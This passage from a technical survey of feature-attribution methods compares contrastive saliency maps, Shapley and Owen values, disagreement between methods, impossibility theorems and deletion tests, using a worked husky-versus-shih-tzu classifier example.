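(The numbers in the bottom row are small because the probabilities are already close to their limits. Only their signs and proportions are comparable with the other rows.)

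For "why dog?", the sum of logits gives the facial mask an attribution of 0, while the log of summed exponentials gives it 0.91. Removing the mask and running the classifier again lowers the probability of dog from 0.955 to 0.910, so the mask did contribute. The sum gives 0 because the mask adds 1 to the husky logit and takes 1 from the shih-tzu logit, and the sum weights the two breeds equally even though the model assigns husky twenty times the probability of shih-tzu.

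One can still defend equal weights. Elisha and colleagues want a group-level explanation to emphasise general dog features, and the snout is such a feature while the mask isn't. The mean of logits, (2, 0, 0.5), matches that description well. The log of summed exponentials gives nearly the same scores as the husky alone, (2, 1, 1), so it roughly explains "dog" by the image's resemblance to a husky. The mean addresses what counts as evidence for dogs in general, while the log of summed exponentials addresses what made the model classify this picture as a dog. Most people who look at a saliency map for one photograph presumably want the second.

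The sum of logits has a more serious fault when there is a foil. As Srinivas and Fleuret showed, adding the same function to every logit changes none of the model's predictions, so it shouldn't change a contrast either. If we again add 3 × ears to all three logits, the contrast between the husky and the other two animals changes from (1, 2, −1) to (1, 2, −4) with sums but stays at (1.5, 1.5, 0) with means. For "why dog rather than cat?", the summed score of the ears goes from −1 to 2, so evidence for the cat becomes evidence for the dog.

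A function shared by all the logits cancels only if the logits' coefficients in the contrast sum to zero. The recipe gives the husky a coefficient of 1 and each of its n rivals a coefficient of −1, which leaves 1 − n times the shared function. The question "why sports car rather than other cars?" involves nine rivals, so −8 times the shared function remains. The shared part of a trained network's logits can be large, and eight times that amount could easily obscure the differences between cars.

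The mean of a group's logits, or the log of their summed exponentials, contains exactly one copy of any term shared by all the logits, however large the group is, so the copies cancel when two groups are contrasted. Dividing each sum by the number of classes in it therefore makes the recipe work with logits. The Grad-CAM example in the appendix doesn't need this correction because it contrasts one class with one other.

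The mean and the log of summed exponentials give the same result in the last column only because the shih-tzu and the cat are equally likely. When one rival is more likely, the log version gives that rival more weight, which makes the log version the same as Wang and Wang's weighted contrast.

### Whether the two axes are independent

Elisha and colleagues call the reference frame and class granularity orthogonal. This is right for logits, since one can choose any fact and leave the foil empty, but not for probabilities, where the foil can't be empty.

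The bottom row of the table shows why. The scores for "why dog rather than cat?" are exactly twice the scores for "why dog?". The cat is the only class that isn't a dog, so p_cat = 1 − p_dog, and therefore

p_dog − p_cat = 2p_dog − 1.

Subtracting 1 doesn't affect the slope, and the 2 only doubles every score. The same algebra applies to a classifier with 1,000 classes if the foil is everything outside the group, so the probability of a group is as contrastive as the probability of a single class. For "why dog?", the ears score 0.95 on the log of summed exponentials because they raise the husky logit, but they score negative on the probability because they raise the cat logit more.

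Visser and colleagues name this foil explicitly in their "dog-vs-rest" score, which takes the log of the summed exponentials for dogs and subtracts the same quantity for all other classes. The result equals ln(p_dog / (1 − p_dog)), the log-odds that the animal is a dog. In the dog example, the slope of this score is (3, 0.91, −1.05), and the slope of the dog probability is the same vector multiplied by 0.043.

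With probabilities, a change of granularity also changes the reference frame. When the question changes from "why husky?" to "why dog?", the shih-tzu moves from the foil to the fact. If we widen the group to include all three animals, the foil is empty, so the probability is 1 for every input and every feature scores zero. That is a sensible answer to "why animal?", because this classifier does not distinguish animals from anything else. The log of summed exponentials instead gives (1.86, 0.86, 1.00), the part that all three logits share.

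Probabilities also distort comparisons between two named classes. The slope of p_husky − p_shih-tzu is (0.12, 0.21, 0.05), so the snout gets a positive score even though it adds equally to both logits. This happens because the snout lowers the cat's probability, and most of that probability goes to the husky. A difference of logits, or equivalently of log-probabilities, gives the snout a score of zero.

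The dependence on a foil shows even in how Elisha and colleagues describe the granularity axis. They expect a class-level explanation of a husky to emphasise its fur pattern or blue eyes, "traits that separate huskies from other dogs". Such an explanation compares huskies with other dogs. The pointwise explanation of the husky logit instead ranks the snout first, a feature that shih-tzus also have.

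The grid's axes are therefore independent under the appendix's definition of a score but not under the main text's. Recording the fact, the foil and the type of score works under both definitions, as long as the entry for a probability lists the remaining classes as the foil.

### Groups taken from the model's own confusions

WordNet groups classes by meaning, but a classifier can confuse things whose meanings are unrelated. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the image classifier GoogleNet gives a photograph of a screwdriver a probability of 0.49 for screwdriver and 0.38 for syringe. The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes are almost identical, but a contrastive pair of maps highlights the handle for the screwdriver and the shaft for the syringe. Choosing which classes to compare by their closeness in WordNet would miss this pair, because the two words are far apart in its hierarchy.

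Xie and colleagues derive their groups of classes, which they call confusion clusters, from the classifier's behaviour. They run the classifier on the training images, list the top classes for each image, and treat each list as a short document. A topic-finding algorithm then groups classes that often appear in the same lists and arranges the groups in a tree. Xie and colleagues had considered grouping classes whose saliency maps overlap, but found no overlap threshold that suited every case. To explain an image, a program takes up to five of its top classes and splits them according to the lowest-level groups in the tree.

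Some clusters arise because objects appear together, not because they look alike. "Mouse" and "computer keyboard" share a cluster for this reason, and Xie and colleagues treat them as competing labels for a single composite object. This seems a little forced, since a photograph of a desk contains both. But the classifier has to divide its probability between them, so contrasting them is meaningful.

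The explanation itself has two stages:

1. For each cluster, the program computes a saliency map for the whole cluster and one for all the other clusters together. It subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive part.
2. For each class, it subtracts the map for the rest of the cluster from the map for the class. It again keeps the positive part, but only inside the region that the first stage found for the cluster.

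The main illustration is a photograph of a cello and a guitar. ResNet-50 assigns probabilities of 0.839 to cello, 0.081 to acoustic guitar, 0.036 to banjo, 0.021 to violin and 0.008 to electric guitar. These classes form two clusters, {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}. The first stage separates the parts of the photograph that support each cluster. In the second stage, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello over violin, and the middle of the strings supports violin over cello. A single-stage method would contrast the cello with the violin and the guitars together, although only violin is a plausible alternative label for the same object.

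In the dog example, the clusters would be {husky, shih-tzu} and {cat}. With gradient times input, the first stage starts from (3, 0.91, −1.05) and keeps (3, 0.91, 0). The second stage contrasts the husky with the shih-tzu, which gives (0, 2, 1), then drops the ears because they lie outside the region from the first stage, leaving (0, 2, 0). The two maps together show that the snout makes the animal a dog and the mask makes it a husky. A single contrast with both the shih-tzu and the cat gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which merges the two reasons.

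However, the method discards the score for the ears. They are evidence for the husky over the shih-tzu, but they are also evidence for the cat over dogs in general, which is why the method discards them. The program also requires base maps without negative values, so the shih-tzu's −1 for the mask becomes 0 before the subtraction, and the mask's final score falls from 2 to 1.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 60 postgraduates taking a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates without such experience. Each person saw two heat maps from one of three methods and had to match them with two labels.

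| Method | Postgraduates correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate map for each class | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| An earlier single-stage contrast | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Two-stage method | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the separate maps were no help. The two-stage method had a large advantage, but that doesn't show that people benefit from the clusters. The single-stage contrast in the study multiplies the maps. Xie and colleagues left out the single-stage version that subtracts them, partly because it is identical to the two-stage method when all the top classes belong to one cluster. For such images, the study compares two ways of contrasting classes, and the grouping does not affect the comparison. The evidence for grouping comes from their deletion-based metrics, on which the two-stage method did better than single-stage subtraction.

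### How large a feature should be

The husky logit in the dog example is additive, so a group's score is the sum of its features' scores. If the snout and the mask form one unit, that unit scores 2 + 1 = 3. When features interact, a group's score can differ from that sum, and dividing the input differently can change which unit gets the most credit.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring. Suppose a model estimates the probability of default as σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where σ is the sigmoid function, x₁ counts payments less than three months overdue, x₂ counts payments more than three months overdue, and x₃ is income. An applicant has the values (0, 40, 20), and the baseline is zero for every feature. Either x₂ or x₃ alone brings the output close to 1, so the Shapley values are about 0, ½ and ½.

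A bank could equally well record the total number of overdue payments and, separately, the number more than three months overdue. The applicant's values are then (40, 40, 20), and the model becomes σ(−10 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which makes the same prediction as the original model for every applicant. Any one of the three features is now enough by itself to bring this applicant's output close to 1, so each gets about ⅓ of the credit. The two features about overdue payments together receive ⅔, compared with ½ before.

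If we treat overdue payments as a single unit from the start, their Shapley value is ½ under both ways of recording them. Chen, Chen and Ye prove that a group's value, computed this way, stays the same under any reversible change to how the group's features are recorded. Summed Integrated Gradients scores also stay the same under changes like the one in the example, but they give overdue payments 0.8, because overdue payments supply 80 of the 100 points that the model adds up.

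Attributions for language models have a similar problem with tokens, the pieces of text a model takes as input. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may be three. Suppose an input contains one word of each kind, and the output depends on both being complete. Each of the four tokens then has a Shapley value of ¼, so the rare word gets ¾ of the credit just because it is split into more tokens. If the features are words instead, each word gets ½.

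Sometimes one wants scores for the small pieces too. The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, first divides the credit among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. For a feature i,

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! × |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! × (v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K)).

Here m is the number of groups and g is the number of features in i's own group. The sum runs over every collection T of other groups and every set K of other features in i's group, and Q is the set of all features in the groups of T. The weights come from random arrival orders, as Shapley's do, except that the members of a group must arrive consecutively. If the first two of three features form a group, four of the six orders are allowed, because the third feature can't arrive between the other two.

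The Owen value gives ½ to the common word's single token and 1/6 to each of the rare word's three tokens. The model needs all four tokens equally, so these scores break the symmetry rule that features with the same role receive the same score. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lists symmetry as the one classical principle that the Owen value violates.

Whoever draws the groups can therefore influence the ranking. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if the snout, the mask and the ears are all present. Each feature then has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the snout and the mask form a group, the Owen values for snout, mask and ears are (¼, ¼, ½), so the ears rank first. If the mask and the ears form a group instead, the values for the same detector are (½, ¼, ¼), and the snout ranks first.

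Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a new game. They add that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. The group's score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Groups can also be nested. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) first divides a picture of a car into the car and the background, then splits each into smaller and smaller regions, down to pixels. *ShapBPT* (2026) traces the use of these deeper hierarchies on images to the SHAP software's Partition Explainer.

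The main practical gain is speed. With six features in groups of two, three and one, the Owen value of a feature in the pair needs 8 differences, whereas its Shapley value needs 32. The O-Shap paper puts the complexity of its full hierarchy between N² and N³ for N features. For 100 features, N³ is a million, while an exact Shapley value requires a 30-digit number of sets. This speed comes from not running the model on most combinations of pieces from different groups. If two distant parts of a picture interact, the hierarchy therefore determines how much of that interaction the scores can reflect.

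A good feature unit also depends on the class question. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary maps highlight the whole bird whether a model correctly labels it a Laysan albatross or mistakes it for a frigatebird. To find the parts responsible, they weaken one small spot at a time in the network's last feature map and record how far the prediction falls. (They call the result an approximate Shapley value. It only measures removals from the complete input, however, which makes it a form of occlusion.)

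Xie and colleagues similarly recommend finer maps for telling classes apart than for locating an object. With Grad-CAM, a finer map comes from a layer further from the output. The granularity of the class and that of the features are logically independent, since a method can explain the class "husky" using large regions or the class "dog" using pixels. But if a single region covers the whole animal, its score can't show which part distinguishes a husky from a shih-tzu.

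### From one case to many

Averaging a local method's scores over many inputs gives a description of the whole model, as Søgaard noted, but the average can hide much of the variation between inputs.

Positive and negative scores may cancel when they are averaged over many inputs. Suppose half the animals in a collection have pointed ears and the baseline is the average animal. Pointed ears then score ½ for the husky logit when they are present and −½ when they are absent, so their average score is zero. The same happens to every feature of every linear model if the baseline is the average of the inputs being explained. An analyst who relied on these averages would wrongly conclude that no feature affects the model's output.

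Visser and colleagues define two averages over a set of images, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. For the ears, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is ½. The absolute average avoids the cancellation but loses the direction, so a concept that always favours the beagle over the foxhound looks the same as one that always favours the foxhound. It is best to report both. If they have the same size, the concept always favours the same class, and if the signed average is much smaller in size, the favoured class varies from image to image.

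Even together, both numbers don't show how the effect is distributed across images. An average of 0.1 could come from a weak effect in every image or from a score of 1 in every tenth image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which scores concepts such as "spotted", averages scores across 200 images to explain a class. It also describes a single ox that a network classified as a dalmatian, with "spotted" accounting for more than half of the dalmatian logit. In an average over 200 images, that ox would contribute only a two-hundredth of its score. Sorting the individual scores and inspecting the extremes is a better way to look for the causes of errors.

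Scope also limits the choice of feature unit, because averaging across cases requires units that mean the same thing in every case. Income and concepts such as "spotted" meet this requirement, but pixels usually don't. The snout appears in a different place in each husky photograph, so averaging the attribution maps for a thousand husky photographs produces a blur around the middle. Pixel averages make sense mainly for aligned images, such as those from a fixed camera.

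Finally, the analyst chooses which cases to explain. Visser and colleagues mention two options, the images that the model assigned to the target class and the images on which it confused the two classes. An average over every image the model labelled "beagle" leaves out the beagles it labelled "foxhound", which are needed to explain why it confuses the two breeds.

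## Why methods disagree, and what no specification can settle

Two maps may conflict only because someone ran them with different settings on the design axes. Classifying methods by these axes doesn't show how often maps conflict in practice, or how many of the conflicts are due to different settings.

### How often explanations conflict

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

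Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The table applies them to two maps from the dog example: the contrast between husky and shih-tzu, (0, 2, 1), and the occlusion scores for the husky probability, (0.42, 0.24, 0.04). The first four measures use each map's top two features, ranked by absolute value.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
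| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over chosen features | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/3 |

The study compared LIME, gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). The data covered criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, 7 features), loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to a convolutional network.

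For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the feature unit may affect how much methods agree, but the two comparisons also involve different methods.

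Some of the measures need to be compared with a chance level. On COMPAS, which has seven features, two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 is about what chance would produce. Rank agreement can be too strict. If two lists have the same order except that one has an extra word at the top, every shared word is one place off and the measure is zero.

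The clearest pattern on COMPAS is that the gradient-based methods split into two pairs. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. People chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

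Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, 36 per cent described no way to resolve the conflict, and 14 per cent suggested a metric such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86 per cent, for people who used arbitrary heuristics or had no answer, therefore seems to come from 12 people.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Krishna and colleagues' study in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers instead hold fixed something that the study let vary, such as the question or the method, which helps separate the causes of disagreement.

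### Three sources of disagreement

Gradient-based methods disagree because they measure different things. As in the investment example from the first section, a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients divide the existing output among the inputs, so conflicting rankings can both be right.

Attribution methods show the same split on logistic regression as on complex models, even though on logistic regression both answers follow directly from the model's weights and neither is false. On complex models, different methods may also generate "differently false explanations", as Krishna and colleagues suspect.

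*MCIR* (2026) handles such comparisons more carefully. On simulated household energy data, its feature ranking correlated at 0.57 with the ranking from LOCO, a method based on predictive loss. The paper treats this number as purely descriptive, because the two methods define importance differently and agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct.

Methods can also disagree because they answer the same question with different modelling choices. *GRANITE* (2026) limits the term "disagreement problem" to roughly this case, after fixing whether the explanation is local or global and whether it scores single features or groups. In its toy example, a feature x₄ enters the model only through the term 2x₄. Marginal removal gives x₄ a linear effect, but conditional removal adds a curved component because x₄ is correlated with another feature. Someone who asks "how much did x₄ matter?"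 has not said which kind of removal to use.

Whether two methods answer different questions or make different modelling choices about the same question depends on how much the user has specified. The two kinds of removal answer different questions for a statistician who knows both, but they are two ways of making one vague question precise for a loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?"

Finally, a program's output may differ from the values its settings define. Suppose it estimates Shapley values for the husky probability by adding the features in one random order. The order snout, mask, ears gives 0.15 for the snout, 0.38 for the mask and 0.04 for the ears. The order ears, mask, snout gives 0.42 for the snout, 0.24 for the mask and −0.09 for the ears. The top feature and the sign of the ears both change, although the model, baseline and summary rule are the same. The exact values for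 the snout and the mask are both 0.30, so which of them ranks first depends on chance even with thousands of orders.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) proposes ways to measure this by running SHAP five times on each instance. It warns that the distance between two sets of scores can be small even when their top features differ. But noise probably explains little of the disagreement on COMPAS, because Krishna and colleagues used all 128 feature subsets, which gives exact Shapley values, and increased the other methods' samples until the scores stopped changing much.

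Numerical errors give the same wrong answer each time, even though they look like noise. For the flat-topped function from the first section, Integrated Gradients should give x = 2 a score of 1. With only five steps and the slope measured at the end of each, it gives 0.8. Checking that the scores sum to the change in output catches this error, but it would miss a bug that swapped two features' scores.

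When a model is retrained, changes in its attribution maps are easy to mistake for noise in the explanation. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-trace classifiers, found a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from models trained with different random seeds. Those models are different functions, so each map may be correct for its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates the same effect by using SHAP throughout and comparing models whose predictions agree.

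*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (meaning here that it ranks every pair). For example, one model of the copied-feature data from the section on baselines returns x₁ and another returns x₂. Their predictions are identical on real inputs, but marginal removal ranks the features in opposite orders for the two models. Conditional removal gives both features 0.25 in both models, which is stable only because it leaves them tied.

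Deng and colleagues infer from conflicting maps that some methods must be unfaithful, assuming that only one attribution is truly faithful. That assumption is reasonable for one model with every setting fixed, but not for a question such as "why husky?", which leaves the settings unspecified.

### Explanations as local approximations

Two of Krishna's co-authors helped to develop a theory of why the methods split as they do. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the original model f near the input x. The best g minimises the expected loss

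E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where ξ is random noise that turns x into nearby inputs and ℓ measures how badly g matches f there. With linear g, eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
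| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | x times a random number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

This scheme fails the coverage test because Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit it. But it groups together gradient and perturbation methods, which most taxonomies separate.

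Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from the scheme. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the flat-topped function, the constant 1 fits perfectly near x = 2 but is off by 1 at x = 0. Every straight line is off by at least ¼ somewhere between 0 and 2, so d is ¼ in absolute error.

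The proof uses little more than the definition of d, since every simple model has a worst input and one can build a neighbourhood around it. That neighbourhood may not matter to any user, but the theorem shows that asking for the best explanation is pointless until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

To choose a method, Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery. If f is itself simple enough to be one of the candidates for g, the method should be able to return f. They draw these recommendations from it:

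- For continuous features, use gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or modify Integrated Gradients and gradient times input so that they pass.
- For features that are only on or off, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- For other discrete features, design a new method, because none of the eight is suitable.

Masking fails on continuous features because it tries only two values of each. If the model is sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so masking does not detect that the output varies with x.

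On a linear model, Integrated Gradients returns each weight times the feature's value instead of the weight, so it fails the model recovery rule. Under this rule, the raw gradient is the better method in the investment example, but it suits only one of the investor's two questions. The proposed modification removes the multiplication by the input, so the scores no longer add up to the investor's capital. Model recovery is a good rule for someone who wants a local copy of the model, but people also ask other questions.

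### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a theorem about a common way of reading scores. People often take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score to mean that changing the feature would not affect the output.

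Fix an input x, a feature j, a distance δ > 0 and a baseline distribution μ. Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways in which the output might depend on feature j within δ of xⱼ. For example, g₀ might rise and g₁ fall. Let F be the class of possible models. F₀ contains the models in F that follow g₀ when feature j moves through this interval and the other features stay as they are in x, and F₁ contains those that follow g₁. The theorem has four conditions:

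- **Completeness.** The scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from μ.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), each feature's score is what it would be if fⱼ were the whole model.
- **Room around the input.** Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains [xⱼ − δ, xⱼ + δ], and μ gives positive probability to the part of the open interval outside [xⱼ − δ, xⱼ + δ].
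- **A rich model class.** For g₀ and for g₁, F contains every function that depends only on feature j, in the given way, when feature j is within δ of xⱼ, and that continues elsewhere as a piecewise linear function with two pieces.

Now consider any test that uses only the scores to decide between g₀ and g₁. Its specificity is its lowest probability of accepting g₀ over all models in F₀, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of accepting g₁ over all models in F₁. For every complete and linear method,

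specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

"Random guessing" here means a test that ignores the scores and accepts g₁ with a fixed probability τ. Its specificity is 1 − τ and its sensitivity is τ, so the two add up to one. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, and it does not imply that scores are wrong half the time on the models people train in practice.

The problem arises even with one feature, for example with an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The model f(x) = x rises throughout. A second model rises as 3x up to x = ½ and then falls as 2 − x. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both, yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof generalises this example by showing that changes to the model away from the input can give the feature any score without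 affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

The theorem still applies after naming a foil or choosing a better baseline. It holds for every baseline that meets its conditions, and f can be a difference of logits as long as the class of such differences is rich enough. Conditional Shapley values can fall outside the theorem, but only because they can violate its linearity condition. In the copied-feature example, they give x₁ a score of 0.25 in a model that uses only x₁, where linearity requires 0.5. When features are independent, they equal marginal Shapley values, and the theorem covers both.

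The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy, do not help to predict local behaviour. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

A complete score divides up a difference from the baseline and was never meant to predict local behaviour, but some users read it as if it did. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome measure.

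Another reply is that training might favour models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule this out, so they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell, for each feature, whether increasing or decreasing it would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image results are less informative because they concern small changes to single pixels, and the SHAP scores for images were estimated by masking pixels in groups.

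Restricting the class to very simple models doesn't always help either. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

Several narrower tasks remain solvable. Most methods recover a linear model's behaviour, and the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and we want to know whether it moves by at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random evaluations never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

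1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The recipient of a single local explanation learns something about the model only if they can also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input, and neither assumption is a setting of the attribution method.

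### Features that help without being informative

Attribution scores can also mislead people about how features relate to the target in the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most popular methods give high scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but help a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model therefore uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

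A numerical version of their simplest case shows how large the effect can be. Let the target y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let x₂ be −3, −1, 1 or 3, independently of y, and let x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ then predicts y perfectly. When y = 1 and x₂ = 3, x₁ is −2. With each feature's average of zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values both give x₁ a score of −2 and x₂ a score of 3. So x₂ gets the larger score even though it is independent of the target, and x₁, which is informative, appears to count against the correct answer.

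Conditional removal reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If we know only that x₂ = 3, or only that x₁ = −2, y could still be either value, so its expected value is zero. We need both features to determine y, so each gets an attribution of ½.

Haufe and colleagues want a significant non-zero score to imply a statistical association between the feature and the target. They argue that the usual purposes of explanation require this. Without it, a doctor may distrust a sound model because an irrelevant feature is highlighted, and a scientist may pursue a false lead. A high score for race or sex might mean that a model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

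A defender of design choices can answer that 3 is the correct score if the question is how far the output falls when we replace x₂ with 0 and leave x₁ alone. The output falls from 1 to −2, so the program uses x₂, which an engineer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know. In the real world, however, raising x₂ by 1 lowers x₁ by 1, and the output stays the same.

This answer shows that the score is not a mistake, but much of the objection remains. Suppose the same model also suits another dataset, in which two independent features each carry their own evidence about the target. At the input (−2, 3), with the same zero baseline, the scores are again −2 and 3, but here x₂ is real evidence. Both explanations have the same foil, baseline, feature unit and summary rule, so listing these choices would not reveal the difference, which is in how the data arose.

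Haufe and colleagues point to Pattern, a method that relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the example, x₂ is unrelated to the output, so Pattern gives it zero. This is right for someone looking for informative features but wrong for the engineer. Even an association does not show what would happen if someone intervened on the feature. Predicting that requires causal knowledge that the model alone does not contain.

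### Whether naming the assumptions is enough

Sarpong and Commey argue that making a method's axioms explicit "converts an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modeling decision". This works well for gradients and gradient times input, because no dispute remains once we state the question each method is used to answer.

An obvious objection is that people still need a reason to choose one method over another. The participants in Krishna and colleagues' online study had short descriptions of all six methods and links to the papers, and many still chose by reputation or by which explanation looked right. Such people would learn more about each method from a reporting checklist, but not which one they need. The checklist would also do little to stop a company from computing several explanations and reporting the most flattering one with its assumptions properly stated.

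Bilodeau et al. and Haufe et al. both recommend starting from the task. The choice of method then often becomes a question of fact again. If a loan applicant wants to know whether an extra $5,000 of income would change the model's answer, someone can add $5,000 to the income and rerun the model. If a method's score contradicts the result, the method is wrong for this purpose, however carefully its axioms are stated.

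Some choices stay open even then. In the min(x₁, x₂) example from the first section, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for the same function differently, so running the model again cannot show which division is better. A user who only needs to predict the output can ignore the difference, but two business partners who want to divide a profit using these scores will have to agree on a rule first.

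## Testing an explanation against the question it answers

Researchers test a saliency map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, running the model again, and seeing how the output changes. They have to choose which output to track and what to replace the removed pixels with. If these choices differ from those used to make the map, a correct map can get a bad score.

### Deletion and insertion

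Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the two most common tests in 2018, together with RISE, an attribution method that runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image. A deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the top few per cent with black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the class that the map explains.
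4. Repeat with the next few per cent until no pixels are left, and compute the area under the curve of recorded probabilities.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from a highly blurred image and puts the original pixels back, most important first, so a large area is good. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022), a sharp change in either curve generally shows that the explanation is faithful and complete.

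The dog example has three features, so a deletion test takes three steps. The occlusion scores for the husky probability, (0.42, 0.24, 0.04), rank the snout first, then the mask, then the ears. Deleting the features in this order changes the probability from 0.909 to 0.488, then 0.245, and finally 0.333. The contrast between husky and shih-tzu, (0, 2, 1), ranks the mask first, then the ears, then the snout, and deleting in that order gives 0.665, 0.488 and 0.333. The probability falls more slowly, so the contrastive map does worse on the test, although it correctly answers "why husky rather than shih-tzu?"

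A deletion test suits pointwise questions because it tracks the probability of one class and ignores where the lost probability goes. Deleting the mask lowers the husky's probability by 0.244, of which 0.199 goes to the shih-tzu. Deleting the snout lowers it by 0.421, but all of that goes to the cat, and the shih-tzu becomes slightly less likely. Someone who asked about the shih-tzu needs to know this difference, which the deletion test doesn't show.

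The two tests can also disagree about the same pointwise question, because deletion favours the feature whose removal from the full input does the most damage, while insertion favours the one that has the most effect by itself. In the dog example, the best order for deletion starts with the snout, and the best order for insertion starts with the mask. The mask alone gives the husky a probability of 0.665, while the snout alone leaves it tied with the shih-tzu at 0.488.

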